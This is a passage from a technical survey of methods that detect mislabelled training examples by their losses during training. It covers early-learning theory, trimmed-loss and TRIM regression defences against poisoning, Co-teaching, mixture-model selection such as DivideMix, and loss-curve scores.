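| 3 | 0.089 | 0.357 | 0.27 | 4.0 | −0.64 |
| 10 | 0.0027 | 0.0108 | 0.0081 | 4.0 | −0.99 |

The prediction for the flipped example stays on the correct side of zero until about t = 0.85. The gap between the residuals is widest at t = 0.70 and then shrinks to zero, while their ratio settles at 4.

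Ranking examples by loss can therefore identify a wrong label at times when a fixed threshold cannot. The flipped example ranks first at any time after t = 0. A threshold of 0.5 on the squared residual flags all five examples at the start, only the flipped one from about t = 0.19 to t = 1.6, and none after that.

The ratio of 4 depends on the noise rate. In a group of equally similar examples where a fraction ρ of the labels are flipped, the slow part of the residual is 2ρ for correctly labelled examples and 2(1 − ρ) for flipped ones, so the ratio tends to (1 − ρ)/ρ. At a noise rate of 40%, it is 1.5. Examples in real data are not equally similar, and a correctly labelled one that resembles few others also loads on eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, so its residual may last as long as that of a wrong label.

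### The same order in neural networks

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues gave random labels to between 20 and 80% of the training images. They trained networks large enough to memorise these labels, with two layers of 4,096 units for MNIST and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels. During this second phase, the share of images for which a tiny change to the pixels changes the predicted class also rose sharply, as one would expect if the network is bending its decision boundary around single examples.

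In another test, they trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 different starting points. On real data, the networks classified some examples correctly almost every time and got others wrong almost every time. With random labels, how often the networks were right varied much less from example to example, since the examples had little pattern in common.

Validation accuracy is indirect evidence, because it is measured on images other than the mislabelled ones. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) tracked the mislabelled images themselves while training a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network at first predicted the true class for many of these images, and switched to the labels it had been given only later.

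The losses show the same thing. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, stopped early and plotted the loss of each example. With 30% random corruption, the losses of clean and corrupted examples formed two roughly separate groups. At 50% the groups began to overlap. On a synthetic dataset of 400 points, the two groups were well apart after 80 iterations and overlapped after 4,500, when the network had fitted the wrong labels. (Overlap in a histogram of tiny losses doesn't by itself prove that the ranking has gone.)

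Language models can behave in the same way. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on sums, some of them with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct answer (5485 in this example) to nearly 100% of the mislabelled sums, although the training data contained only wrong answers for those sums. The models memorised the wrong answers afterwards.

### What the theorems prove

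Liu and colleagues prove that even a linear classifier learns first and memorises later, so depth is not necessary for this behaviour. Their inputs come from two Gaussian clouds in p dimensions, centred on a unit vector and on its negative. A coin toss replaces each label with probability Δ, so the noise rate is Δ/2. The number of examples n and the dimension p both go to infinity, with p/n between 1 − Δ/2 and 1, while the spread σ in each coordinate stays fixed and small. Each point then lies about σ√p from the centre of its cloud, much further than the distance of 2 between the centres. Most of each input is therefore random detail that no other example shares, which the classifier can eventually use to memorise labels.

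The gradient of the cross-entropy is a sum of the inputs, each weighted by the predicted probability minus the label. At the start, all the weights have a similar size, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of the gradient, which points along the line between the two class centres. As the classifier improves, the weights of correctly labelled examples shrink and those of mislabelled ones grow. This early phase lasts for at least on the order of 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate. At its end, the classifier predicts the true classes of the mislabelled examples more accurately than it did at the start. After that, the mislabelled examples begin to dominate the gradient, and the classifier eventually memorises every wrong label.

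An example's weight in the gradient has size 1 − p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of its label, so a higher loss means a larger weight. Early in training, the losses of correct labels therefore fall while those of wrong labels rise.

The theorem of Li and colleagues is closer to the kernel calculation. It concerns a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on squared loss. They write the residuals as the sum of a clean part (the true labels minus the predictions) and the label corruption (the given labels minus the true ones). Let J be the matrix of gradients of all the outputs with respect to the parameters. The neural tangent kernel matrix is JJᵀ, so the squared singular values of J correspond to the eigenvalues v. Li and colleagues prove that the clean part lies along the directions with large singular values and the corruption along those with small ones.

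The theorem requires strong assumptions. The inputs must form K tight clusters of roughly equal size, and all the examples in a cluster must have the same true label. The hidden layer must be wide enough and have a smooth activation function. The classes are labelled with numbers between −1 and 1 that are at least δ apart, and at most a fraction δ/8 of the labels in any cluster can be wrong. Under these assumptions, after at most on the order of K steps, the network's prediction for every training example is closer to the true label than to any other. For two classes labelled −1 and 1, the theorem allows up to 25% wrong labels in each cluster. For ten equally spaced classes it allows less than 3%, although networks in experiments tolerate far more.

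Li and colleagues also show why fitting the wrong labels takes so long. If two inputs lie a distance ε apart and their labels differ by δ, the weights have to move at least about δ/ε from their starting values to fit both. The weights therefore have to move far to memorise a wrong label among very similar, correctly labelled examples. Their measurements on 10,000 images of aeroplanes and cars suggest that the division into fast and slow directions exists in practice. Only 10 to 20 singular values of J exceeded a tenth of the largest. Since the learning speed along a direction is proportional to the square of its singular value, the network would learn along all the other directions at less than a hundredth of the top speed, as long as the linear approximation holds.

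That theorem, like the kernel approximation, keeps the network close to its starting weights. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, drop this restriction for a small convolutional network. Each input has two patches, one containing a signal that gives away the class and the other containing random noise. The analysis follows how strongly the network has learned the signal, γ, and how strongly it has learned the noise patch of each single example, ρ_i. The network's output in favour of the given label is then approximately

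γ + ρ_i if the label is correct, and ρ_i − γ if it is wrong.

In the first stage, γ is larger than every ρ_i, so the network assigns every mislabelled example to its true class. The logistic loss equals log 2, about 0.69, when the output is zero. At the end of this stage, every correct label therefore has a loss of at most log 2 and every wrong label a loss of at least log 2. In the second stage, ρ_i overtakes γ for a constant fraction of the examples, and the network fits their wrong labels.

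So a fixed threshold can separate the two groups perfectly, but the theorem guarantees this only at a particular moment in training, which nobody can compute for a real dataset. Han and colleagues suggest using the peak of validation accuracy instead. Their result also requires very high-dimensional inputs, with dimension at least of the order of n². They did see the two stages in a standard VGG network trained to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes with 20% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the wrong labels dropped, then climbed to 100%.

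### Comparing losses within one label

How useful a higher loss is for detecting wrong labels depends on which examples are compared. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, study the losses of an ideal model that has learned how often each class receives each label but has not learned any individual label. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. For an input of true class i, the model that minimises the expected cross-entropy gives label k the probability T_ik, the corresponding entry of the transition matrix, so the loss for that label is −log T_ik.

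Among examples labelled k, the correctly labelled ones have a loss of −log T_kk and those that really belong to class i have a loss of −log T_ik. The correctly labelled ones have the lower loss if T_kk exceeds T_ik for every other class i. The theorem assumes this, together with T_kk > T_ki, without which the model would not predict the right class.

These conditions don't make losses comparable between different labels. Suppose annotators label 40% of cats correctly and spread the rest evenly over nine other classes, label 45% of trucks "automobile", and label 90% of automobiles correctly. Both conditions can hold here, but a correctly labelled cat has a loss of 0.92, while a truck labelled "automobile" has a loss of only 0.80. Ranking the whole dataset from highest to lowest loss would therefore put the correct cat labels above the wrong truck labels. Ranking only the examples labelled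 "automobile" gives the right order, because the trucks have a loss of 0.80 and the real automobiles have a loss of 0.11.

Gui and colleagues therefore rank the examples separately for each label. They also average each example's loss over the epochs, because training on small random batches makes the loss fluctuate a lot from one epoch to the next. On CIFAR-10, they selected the low-loss examples and checked how many had correct labels. With 40% asymmetric noise between similar classes, 91.98% of the selected examples had correct labels when all examples were ranked together by average loss, and 94.96% when each label was ranked separately. With 50% uniform noise, separate rankings made almost no difference (94.59% against 94.65%), which makes sense because T_kk is then the same for every class.

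Training time does not appear in the theorem. It still holds for a model whose probabilities differ from the ideal ones by less than half of T_kk − T_ik, which is 0.225 for the trucks and automobiles above. A network that has memorised a truck as an automobile gives that label a probability near 1 instead of 0.45, so the guarantee no longer applies. Early training matters because the network may come close to the ideal model before it memorises anything.

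### When the wrong label is the pattern

All of these results require the correct label to be more common than the wrong one among similar examples. If we flip three of the five labels in the kernel example instead of one, the residuals at t = 1 are 0.72 for the two correct labels and 0.50 for the three wrong ones. This completely reverses the ranking, giving an AUC of 0. Gui and colleagues saw the same reversal on CIFAR-10 when they moved 60% of each class to the next class. Their formula gives a loss of 0.92 for the correct labels and 0.51 for the wrong ones.

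An overall noise rate well below 50% doesn't rule this out. If annotators call nearly every truck photographed at night an automobile, the wrong label is the majority in that region even if the class as a whole is mostly correct. The transition matrix still looks harmless, but the assumption behind it, that errors depend only on the true class, is false. Li and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting the errors in every cluster, while Han and colleagues and Gui and colleagues leave noise that depends on the input to future work. Since human errors do concentrate on particular images, this is probably the most important gap between the theorems and practice. (A backdoor trigger is a shared pattern too, and a network may learn it early.)

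Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tested the extreme case by giving every MNIST training image a label drawn from the nine wrong digits, so the network had only wrong labels to learn from. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% of random guessing. The network had learned which digit each image was never labelled as. Gui and colleagues' formula would predict this result when T_kk is zero.

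The account also fails if the shared pattern is hard to learn. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that models trained on arithmetic tasks quickly reached 100% training accuracy but became accurate on new problems only much later. With all three optimisers tried, they memorised the wrong labels faster than the correct ones, so early loss would be misleading on these tasks. The difference was larger at lower noise rates. The models trained on sums in *Reason to Rote* gave the opposite result because they had learned to add before they began to memorise. The result depends on whether a model learns the rule before it memorises examples, which one cannot assume for a new task.

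### How long the early period lasts

In the kernel model, halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps needed to reach any given t but leaves the losses at that t unchanged, provided the steps are small. The length of the early period is inversely proportional to the learning rate in Han and colleagues' analysis, as is Liu and colleagues' lower bound. The choice of optimiser also matters. Baygorrea and Gomes trained networks on corrupted labels for 200 epochs with Adam, but none reached 99.9% training accuracy, so they used ordinary stochastic gradient descent to study what happens beyond that point.

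More noise shortens the period in which the model predicts the true class for flipped examples. In a large group of similar examples, the model learns the shared part almost at once, and the period lasts until about t = log(2(1 − ρ))/v, where ρ is the noise rate and v is the small eigenvalue. It is about three times as long at a noise rate of 10% as at 40%. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) derives a similar dependence for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training small low-rank additions to its frozen weights. With LoRA, the period is proportional to log(1/ρ), so it is 2.5 times as long at 10% as at 40%, and a lower rank extends it. The LoRA result comes from comparing the rough sizes of the clean and noisy gradients, so the factor of 2.5 is only approximate.

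At high noise rates, the two phases may not be distinct. Baygorrea and Gomes tracked a measure that is zero when a network's predictions are uniform or completely certain, and positive in between. At noise rates up to 40%, the measure peaked before memorisation began, but at 60% and above it peaked during memorisation. They also warn that the measured start of memorisation depends on how memorisation is defined, because a network matches some wrong labels by chance.

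Larger models generally memorise sooner. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* found this with noisy labels, and Arpit and colleagues found that adding hidden units reduced the time needed to fit data with noisy inputs, up to a limit. In Han and colleagues' formula, the early period instead grows with width, because their network divides its output by the number of units, which slows training. A proportionally higher learning rate cancels this effect.

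More data makes wrong labels easier to detect by their loss. The early period that Han and colleagues describe lengthens in proportion to the number of examples, and Gui and colleagues found a wider gap between the losses of correct and wrong labels when they trained on their whole noisy dataset than on a quarter of it. Regularisation can also help. Of the methods Arpit and colleagues compared, dropout was the best at limiting the memorisation of random labels without lowering validation accuracy on real data.

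Pretraining should lengthen the early period if it makes the model's representations of images in the same class more similar. Raising the similarity in the five-point example from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the eigenvalues to 4.6 and 0.1, and the model then predicts the flipped example's true class until t = 4.7 instead of 0.85. This result comes from a toy model, and a longer early period still ends, as it did when Li, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks.

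## Selecting low-loss examples during training

Examples with wrong labels tend to have a higher loss early in training, so an algorithm can use the difference to select examples before the network memorises the wrong labels. Under the small-loss criterion, it treats the examples with the lowest losses as correctly labelled and trains only on those. The aim is to produce a better model, but the rejected examples also form a list of suspected errors. Statisticians were already using the idea for regression in the 1980s.

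### Least trimmed squares

Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of all the squared residuals, so a single wild target can move the fit any distance. Least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1984, minimises the sum of only the h smallest. The usual way to compute it is a loop:

1. Fit the model to a starting set of examples.
2. Compute the squared residuals of all n examples and keep the h smallest.
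3. Refit the model to those h examples, and return to step 2 until the set stops changing.

Neither refitting nor reselecting can increase the sum of squared residuals over the kept examples. There are only finitely many sets of h examples, so the sum eventually stops falling.

In the earlier five-point example, the ordinary fit gave the corrupted point at x = 4 the same loss as a sound one. With h = 3, the loop keeps the first three points and refits, which gives the true line. The corrupted point then has a residual of 5, and the others have 0.

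The loop does worse when the corrupted point appears twice. With h = 4, the true number of sound points, the first fit has a residual of −2.5 at the sound point x = 3, which the loop drops, and four other points tie at 1.25. However the loop breaks this tie, it ends with both corrupted points and only two sound ones. This is a local minimum, because the sum of the kept squares is 0.98 or 1.85, while keeping the four sound points would give 0.

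The standard remedy is to start from many small random sets and keep the result with the lowest sum. Any two uncorrupted points here would give the true line immediately. Larger models need larger starting sets, which are less likely to be free of corrupted examples. With 40% of the targets corrupted, a random set of 20 examples, enough to fit 20 parameters, is entirely uncorrupted about once in 27,000 tries.

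The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of the data that must be corrupted to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For ordinary least squares on n examples, it is 1/n. For least trimmed squares, it is roughly the share of the data left out, up to a maximum of about one half when the method keeps just over half of the examples. This guarantee applies to the true minimum of the trimmed loss, not to whatever solution the training loop finds. Shen and Sanghavi (2018) point out in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* that finding the true minimum is hard even in linear regression. The guarantee also only keeps the estimate within bounds, so the estimate can still be quite wrong.

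Trimming identifies sound examples because a small model can't fit the corrupted ones too. An overparameterised network can fit any h examples perfectly, whatever their labels, so every possible selection has a trimmed loss near zero and the minimum no longer favours the sound ones. Selection therefore has to rely on the order in which the network learns examples, using losses from before it has fitted them all.

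### Trimmed losses in networks and poisoned regressions

Shen and Sanghavi allow any per-example loss in place of the squared residual. Their method, iterative trimmed loss minimisation, keeps a chosen share α of the examples, those with the lowest loss, retrains on them, recomputes the loss of every example in the dataset and selects again. For networks, they restart from new random weights in each round. On CIFAR-10, they stopped training early in the first four rounds, because losses late in training may already reflect memorised labels, and then ran four rounds with full training.

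They prove convergence for generalised linear models, in which the target is a known function of a weighted sum of fixed features, plus noise. The corruption may affect the targets but not the features. In the linear case, each round at least halves the distance to the true weights, up to an error that depends on the noise, provided that α is smaller than the true share of uncorrupted examples, that this share is above a certain constant, and that every large enough subset of the data determines the weights well. When the wrong targets are random, convergence speeds up as the estimate improves.

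The theorem does not guarantee the exact answer even with unlimited data, and in simulations with 100 features the error stopped shrinking as the dataset grew. If the wrong targets follow a second consistent rule, and each rule covers more than a share α of the data, the loop can converge to either rule, depending on where it starts. The theorems also require more examples than features, on the order of d log d for d features, so they do not apply to a network that can fit every target.

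In their experiments on CIFAR-10, 40% of the images in each class received the same wrong label. Ordinary training reached 62.03% accuracy, the trimmed version 81.01%, and training on only the correctly labelled images 90.14%. Repeating the selection can also remove more of the corrupted examples. When they trained an image generator on a mixture of 70% handwritten digits and 30% pictures of clothing, the share of digits among the selected images rose from 78% after one round to 97% after five.

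*Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) applies the trimming loop to regression data that an attacker has poisoned. The attacker adds αn points to n legitimate ones, where α is now the poisoning rate and is below 1. The defence, called TRIM, fits a regression to a random set of n points, keeps the n points from the full set with the smallest residuals, and repeats the fit and selection until the loss stops changing. In practice this took at most a few dozen rounds.

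TRIM comes with a bound that holds whatever the attacker does. Let L be the mean squared error of the regression fitted to the legitimate points alone. Those n points are one of the sets that TRIM could choose, so the best set has a total squared error of at most nL. At most αn of its members are poisoned, leaving at least (1 − α)n legitimate ones. Their mean squared error is therefore at most

nL / ((1 − α)n) = L / (1 − α),

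or 1.25L at a poisoning rate of 20%. The bound concerns the best possible set and only the legitimate points in it, so it allows a poor fit to the legitimate points that TRIM discards. In most of the experiments the error was less than 1.01 times what it would have been without poisoning. The attacks were severe: on a dataset of patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, poisoning at 20% changed the predicted dose by 139% for half of the patients.

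Poisoned points with small residuals can survive TRIM, which matters little in this setting because points close to the legitimate regression line hardly move it. (A backdoored example with a low loss can do much more harm.)

### Two networks that select for each other

Retraining a large network from scratch in every round is expensive. Co-teaching, which Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, introduced, makes the selection inside each mini-batch instead. It trains two networks with the same architecture but different starting weights:

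1. Both networks compute the loss of every example in the batch.
2. Each network picks the examples to which it gives the lowest losses.
3. Each network takes a gradient step on the examples that the other one picked.

The share of the batch that each network picks shrinks according to the schedule

R(T) = 1 − τ·min(T/T_k, 1),

where T is the number of epochs so far, τ is the final share to drop and T_k is the epoch at which the schedule levels off. Han and colleagues set τ to the noise rate and T_k to 10. At a noise rate of 45% and a batch size of 128, a network picks about 122 examples after one epoch, 99 after five and 70 from the tenth epoch on. Early on, the losses are not yet informative and the network has not memorised much, so keeping nearly everything does little damage.

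In Co-teaching, two networks exchange the examples they select, which is meant to break a feedback loop. If a single network selects a mislabelled example and trains on it, the example's loss falls and the network becomes more likely to select it again. With the exchange, the other network trains on that example, but may still give it a high loss and leave it out of its own selection. This only helps when the two networks make different mistakes. If a group of similar images has the same wrong label, both networks will probably learn it.

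On CIFAR-10, Co-teaching's second network helped most when the noise was asymmetric. With 45% of each class relabelled as the next class, ordinary training reached 49.50% test accuracy, a single network selecting its own examples reached 58.14%, and Co-teaching reached 72.62%. With 50% symmetric noise, the figures were 48.87%, 71.10% and 74.02%. These 2018 results use artificial noise and measure the final model's accuracy rather than how well each method detects wrong labels.

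Selecting a fixed share of each batch also causes errors, because the number of wrong labels varies between batches. At a noise rate of 45%, that number has a standard deviation of 5.6 in a random batch of 128. Selecting exactly 70 examples will therefore often keep a few wrong labels or drop a few right ones, even if the losses separate the two groups perfectly.

### Mixture models fitted to the losses

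Instead of fixing a share in advance, one can estimate from the losses themselves how many labels are wrong. A mixture model treats the losses as draws from two distributions, one for sound examples and one for corrupted ones. Given the two densities and their weights, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an example with loss ℓ is corrupted:

P(corrupted | ℓ) = π_c p_c(ℓ) / (π_s p_s(ℓ) + π_c p_c(ℓ)),

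where the subscripts stand for sound and corrupted, and π_c is the estimated noise rate.

Suppose the losses of sound examples are normal with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.2, those of corrupted examples are normal with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.6, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted densities are then:

| Loss | Sound | Corrupted | Probability of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
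| 0.7 | 0.2160 | 0.0127 | 6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0035 | 0.0332 | 90% |

An example with a loss of about 0.88 is equally likely to be corrupted or sound. Flagging every example above that loss would flag 97% of the corrupted examples and 0.2% of the sound ones. If only 2% of the examples were corrupted and the loss distributions of corrupted and sound examples stayed the same, an example with a loss of 1.0 would have a 44% probability of being corrupted, rather than 90%.

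The algorithm estimates these means and weights by expectation maximisation, which doesn't require any examples whose labels are known to be correct. It starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The first computes each example's probability of corruption under the current distributions. The second re-estimates both distributions, weighting each example by its probability of belonging to each one.

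Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, used beta distributions instead of normal ones, because the losses of correctly labelled images pile up near zero. They first divide all the losses by the largest one so that they lie between 0 and 1. The beta density is proportional to ℓ^(a−1)(1 − ℓ)^(b−1), and they obtain its parameters from the weighted mean m and variance s² of the losses:

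a = m(m(1 − m)/s² − 1), b = a(1 − m)/m.

For example, if the mean and standard deviation are both 0.1, a is 0.8 and b is 7.2. Because a is below 1, the density keeps rising as the loss approaches zero. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put 16% of its probability on negative losses, which are impossible.

After each epoch, Arazo and colleagues refit the mixture and use each example's probability of corruption, w, to correct its training target. The new target gives weight 1 − w to the original label and w to the network's own prediction. They combined this with mixup, an augmentation method that trains on blends of two images and their labels. In one test they gave 80% of the CIFAR-10 images a random label, so about 72% of the labels were wrong. Ordinary training ended at 26.3% accuracy and the combined method at 86.6%.

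DivideMix, a method from Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, combines a mixture model with the exchange between two networks. Both networks first train on all the data for a warm-up period, which is 10 epochs on CIFAR-10. From then on, at every epoch:

1. Each network's losses are the input to a mixture of two normal distributions, which gives every example a probability of being correctly labelled.
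2. Examples with a probability of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the others lose theirs.
3. Each network trains on the division that the other network's losses produced.

The images without labels stay in training, with the two networks' averaged predictions as their new targets. For images that keep their labels, the target is a weighted average of the given label and the network's prediction, with less weight on doubtful labels.

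Whether a beta or a normal mixture works better appears to depend on the data. Li and colleagues report that the beta mixture became too flat and failed on asymmetric noise, while *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) found it better than the normal one for text. The choice usually has little effect on the ranking, because any probability that rises with the loss puts the examples in the same order. It mainly changes where the cutoff between clean and corrupted examples falls. Arazo and colleagues measured an AUC about 5 points higher with the beta mixture at 80% noise, but they fed the probabilities back into training, which changes the losses.

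A mixture works only if the losses form two visible groups, whatever its shape. With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that most losses were near zero after the warm-up alone, so the mixture could not separate them. They added a penalty on confident predictions, which spread the losses out again.

### A threshold from random labels

Song, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and On-the-fly Dataset Denoising for Image Classification*, set a loss threshold without estimating the noise rate. They work out how high an example's loss would be if its label were completely random, and remove examples with similar losses.

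To find out, they simulate random labels using only the last layer of the partly trained network. They draw a vector of standard normal numbers, set the negative ones to zero, and feed the result to the last layer, which returns a score z_j for each class j. They then pick a class k at random and compute its cross-entropy loss:

ℓ = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_k.

Repeating this many times gives a distribution of losses. The threshold is a low percentile of that distribution, the 10th in the main experiments, so about 90% of truly random labels should give losses above it. The algorithm filters the training set once, at epoch 75 of 200 in these experiments. It removes every example whose loss is above the threshold and trains on the rest.

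The simulation closely matched the real losses of randomly labelled images on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, at 20% and 40% noise. It depends on a high learning rate, at which the network makes little progress on random labels, so examples have to be removed before the learning rate falls. Song and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels with random ones and found that removing high-loss examples raised validation accuracy from 55.7% to 72.4%. Without added noise, accuracy was 81.6% with ordinary training and 81.8% with removal, so discarding some correctly labelled examples did not visibly reduce accuracy.

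This method has more difficulty detecting consistent labelling errors. A ten-class model that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30 on any label. In the earlier example, where 30% of trucks were labelled "automobile", the wrong label had a loss of only 1.20, which may well be below the threshold for keeping an example.

### Guessing the noise rate

TRIM, Co-teaching and trimmed loss minimisation all require the user to set how many examples to drop. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested TRIM with assumed poisoning rates from 0 to 10%. If the assumed rate was too low, poisoned points stayed in the data, and if it was too high, TRIM removed useful legitimate ones. Either mistake raised the error on new data.

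The true rate is not necessarily the best setting. Han and colleagues varied the share that Co-teaching drops and measured its test accuracy on MNIST:

| Share dropped ÷ noise rate | 45% asymmetric noise | 50% symmetric noise | 20% symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.74% | 75.89% | 94.94% |
| 0.75 | 77.86% | 82.00% | 96.25% |
| 1 | 87.63% | 91.32% | 97.25% |
| 1.25 | 97.89% | 98.62% | 98.90% |
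| 1.5 | 69.47% | 79.43% | 99.39% |

If an algorithm drops exactly as many examples as there are wrong labels, each correct label it drops leaves one wrong label in the training data. Dropping a few more examples removes some of these wrong labels. But at a noise rate of 45%, raising the fraction dropped from 1.25 to 1.5 times the noise rate lowered accuracy by 28 points, so this fraction needs to be chosen carefully.

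People often tune the share of examples to keep on a validation set, which works best if someone has checked its labels. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) write in *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* that the noise rate is especially difficult to estimate when errors depend on the individual input, as human errors do. Mixture models and the random-label threshold avoid this problem only by making assumptions about the distribution of losses.

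### Mistakes that reinforce themselves

Han, Niu and colleagues (2018) observe in *SIGUA* that selection has to wait until the losses are informative, but by then the network may have trained on many wrong labels several times. They therefore take small gradient steps that raise the loss on the suspected labels, so that the network unlearns them. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) instead delays selection, training both networks to convergence with a regulariser before applying Co-teaching. This proved more stable than tuning the schedule, but it may be risky unless the regulariser prevents most of the memorisation.

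On real data, the period when loss separates correct labels from wrong ones can be almost nonexistent. Arazo and colleagues tried their method on Clothing1M, a million shopping photographs with labels taken from the surrounding text. The wrong labels mostly name similar garments. A network pretrained on ImageNet fitted many of them within a single epoch, which left little difference in loss for the mixture model to detect. They suspected that the structured noise and the low learning rate were responsible. Their method reached just over 71% accuracy, compared with just over 69% for ordinary training, a far smaller gain than on CIFAR-10.

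Replacing labels with predictions adds another feedback loop, because the network then trains on its own mistakes. Arazo and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the images given random labels. The version that had worked with 80% random labels ended at 9.9% accuracy, no better than chance. It reached 68.7% only after they changed how the method blended images and introduced the predictions more gradually.

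### Correct examples with a high loss

Selection keeps the examples that are easy to fit, which are not always correctly labelled. In an experiment by Xia and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with a noise rate of 30% and errors that depended on the image, some low-loss examples had wrong labels. Selection also discards some correct but unusual examples, which may be the ones the model would learn most from. Ranking within each label, as described earlier, prevents whole classes from disappearing but does not protect difficult images within a class.

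Xia and colleagues therefore reduce an example's weight gradually as its loss rises. One of their functions replaces the loss L with log(1 + L/c), which multiplies the example's gradient by 1/(c + L). With c = 2, an example with a loss of 0.1 has 0.95 times the weight of an example with zero loss, and one with a loss of 4 has 0.33 times that weight. Examples with losses above a cut-off have zero weight, but the algorithm regularly removes the cut-off for a while so that they can contribute again.

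A more recent method, LiNC, compares each loss with how uncertain the model is about the input. Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026), in *LiNC*, give every training example a trust value, which starts at 1 and sets how much the training target relies on the given label instead of the model's prediction. The gradient of the loss with respect to this value is

−log p_y − H(p),

where the first term is the usual cross-entropy loss and H(p) is the entropy of the whole prediction. Training lowers the trust value when this quantity is positive. For an image to which the model gives ten equally likely classes, the loss and the entropy are both 2.30, so the gradient is zero and the high loss doesn't count against the label. If the model instead gives another class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly, the loss is 4.50 and the entropy only 0.54, so trust falls quickly.

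After five epochs, LiNC fits a mixture of three normal distributions to the trust values and changes only the labels in the lowest group. In preliminary experiments, using two groups changed many correct labels. On a dataset of abdominal scans with 20% symmetric noise, the trust values had an AUC of 0.984, while the best of seven competing scores reached 0.913. The third group is meant to help separate careless labels from scans on which doctors would disagree. But Moturu and colleagues added all of this noise at random, so the result does not establish that the method can make that distinction.

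### What selection does to later losses

When selection works, it preserves the difference in loss between correctly and wrongly labelled examples, which ordinary training would erase. Li and colleagues found that after ten further epochs of DivideMix with 40% asymmetric noise, the losses of correctly labelled images had fallen, while those of most wrongly labelled images were still high. Arazo and colleagues saw the same pattern at 80% noise with their corrected training, whereas ordinary training fitted the wrong labels.

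The earlier kernel model, with one flipped label among five, shows how much depends on the timing. Suppose that training drops the flipped example at time t and continues on the other four until it fits them exactly. The final residual of the flipped example, in absolute size, is then:

| Flipped example dropped at | Final residual |
|---|---|
| t = 0 | 1.80 |
| t = 0.3 | 1.60 |
| t = 1 | 1.16 |
| t = 3 | 0.43 |
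| never | 0 |

The first value is the leave-one-out residual from earlier, since the model never trains on the flipped example. Dropping the example later leaves a smaller gap, because the model retains part of what it memorised. This is a good reason to restart from new weights after each selection, as Shen and Sanghavi do. Training the flipped example towards the correct label, as DivideMix is designed to do, would widen the gap to 2.

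The same mechanism preserves selection mistakes. If training drops one of the correctly labelled examples from the start and keeps the flipped one, the correct example ends with a residual of 0.6 and the flipped one with 0. Leaving an example out tends to keep its loss high whether or not its label is correct, so a large gap in loss between kept and dropped examples at the end of training is poor evidence that the selection was right.

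## Scores that summarise the whole training run

A network that has fitted every label may give a wrong label the same tiny loss as a right one. But it usually fitted the wrong label later, so a record of the losses during training can still separate the two. The simplest summary of that record is the area under the loss curve. With one measurement per epoch, this is the sum of an example's losses, or equivalently (for ranking) their average:

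A_i = (1/T) Σ_t ℓ_i(t),

where ℓ_i(t) is the loss of example i in epoch t and T is the number of epochs. Here are made-up cross-entropy losses for two examples over six epochs:

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Wrong label | 2.40 | 2.60 | 2.10 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.42 |

The final losses are equal, but the area under the loss curve is more than three times as large for the example with the wrong label. Over four fifths of the difference comes from epochs 2 to 4. Training computes these losses anyway, so a running total requires storing only one extra number per example. Storing the full curves for 50,000 examples over 200 epochs takes about 40 megabytes.

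In the kernel model used earlier, the area has an exact meaning. The residuals start at y, end at zero and satisfy dr/dt = −Kr. Integrating both sides over the whole run gives

∫ r dt = K⁻¹y = α,

so the area under an example's residual curve is its weight α in the fitted model. In the earlier example of two near-identical photographs with the same wrong label, these weights still ranked the pair as most suspicious, while the leave-one-out residual ranked it as least suspicious.

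### Repeating the informative part of training

An ordinary run passes from underfitting to overfitting only once, so only a few epochs may be informative. Huang, Qu and colleagues, in *O2U-Net*, repeat this passage many times. They first train at a constant learning rate until validation accuracy levels off. They then lower the rate from r₁ to r₂ over c epochs, reset it and start again:

r(t) = (1 − s(t))r₁ + s(t)r₂, where s(t) = (1 + ((t − 1) mod c))/c.

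With the paper's settings of r₁ = 0.01, r₂ = 0.001 and c = 10, the learning rate falls from 0.0091 to 0.001 over ten epochs and then jumps back to 0.0091. The jump disrupts the network's near-perfect fit to the training data, and loss rises more on examples with wrong labels than on those with correct ones.

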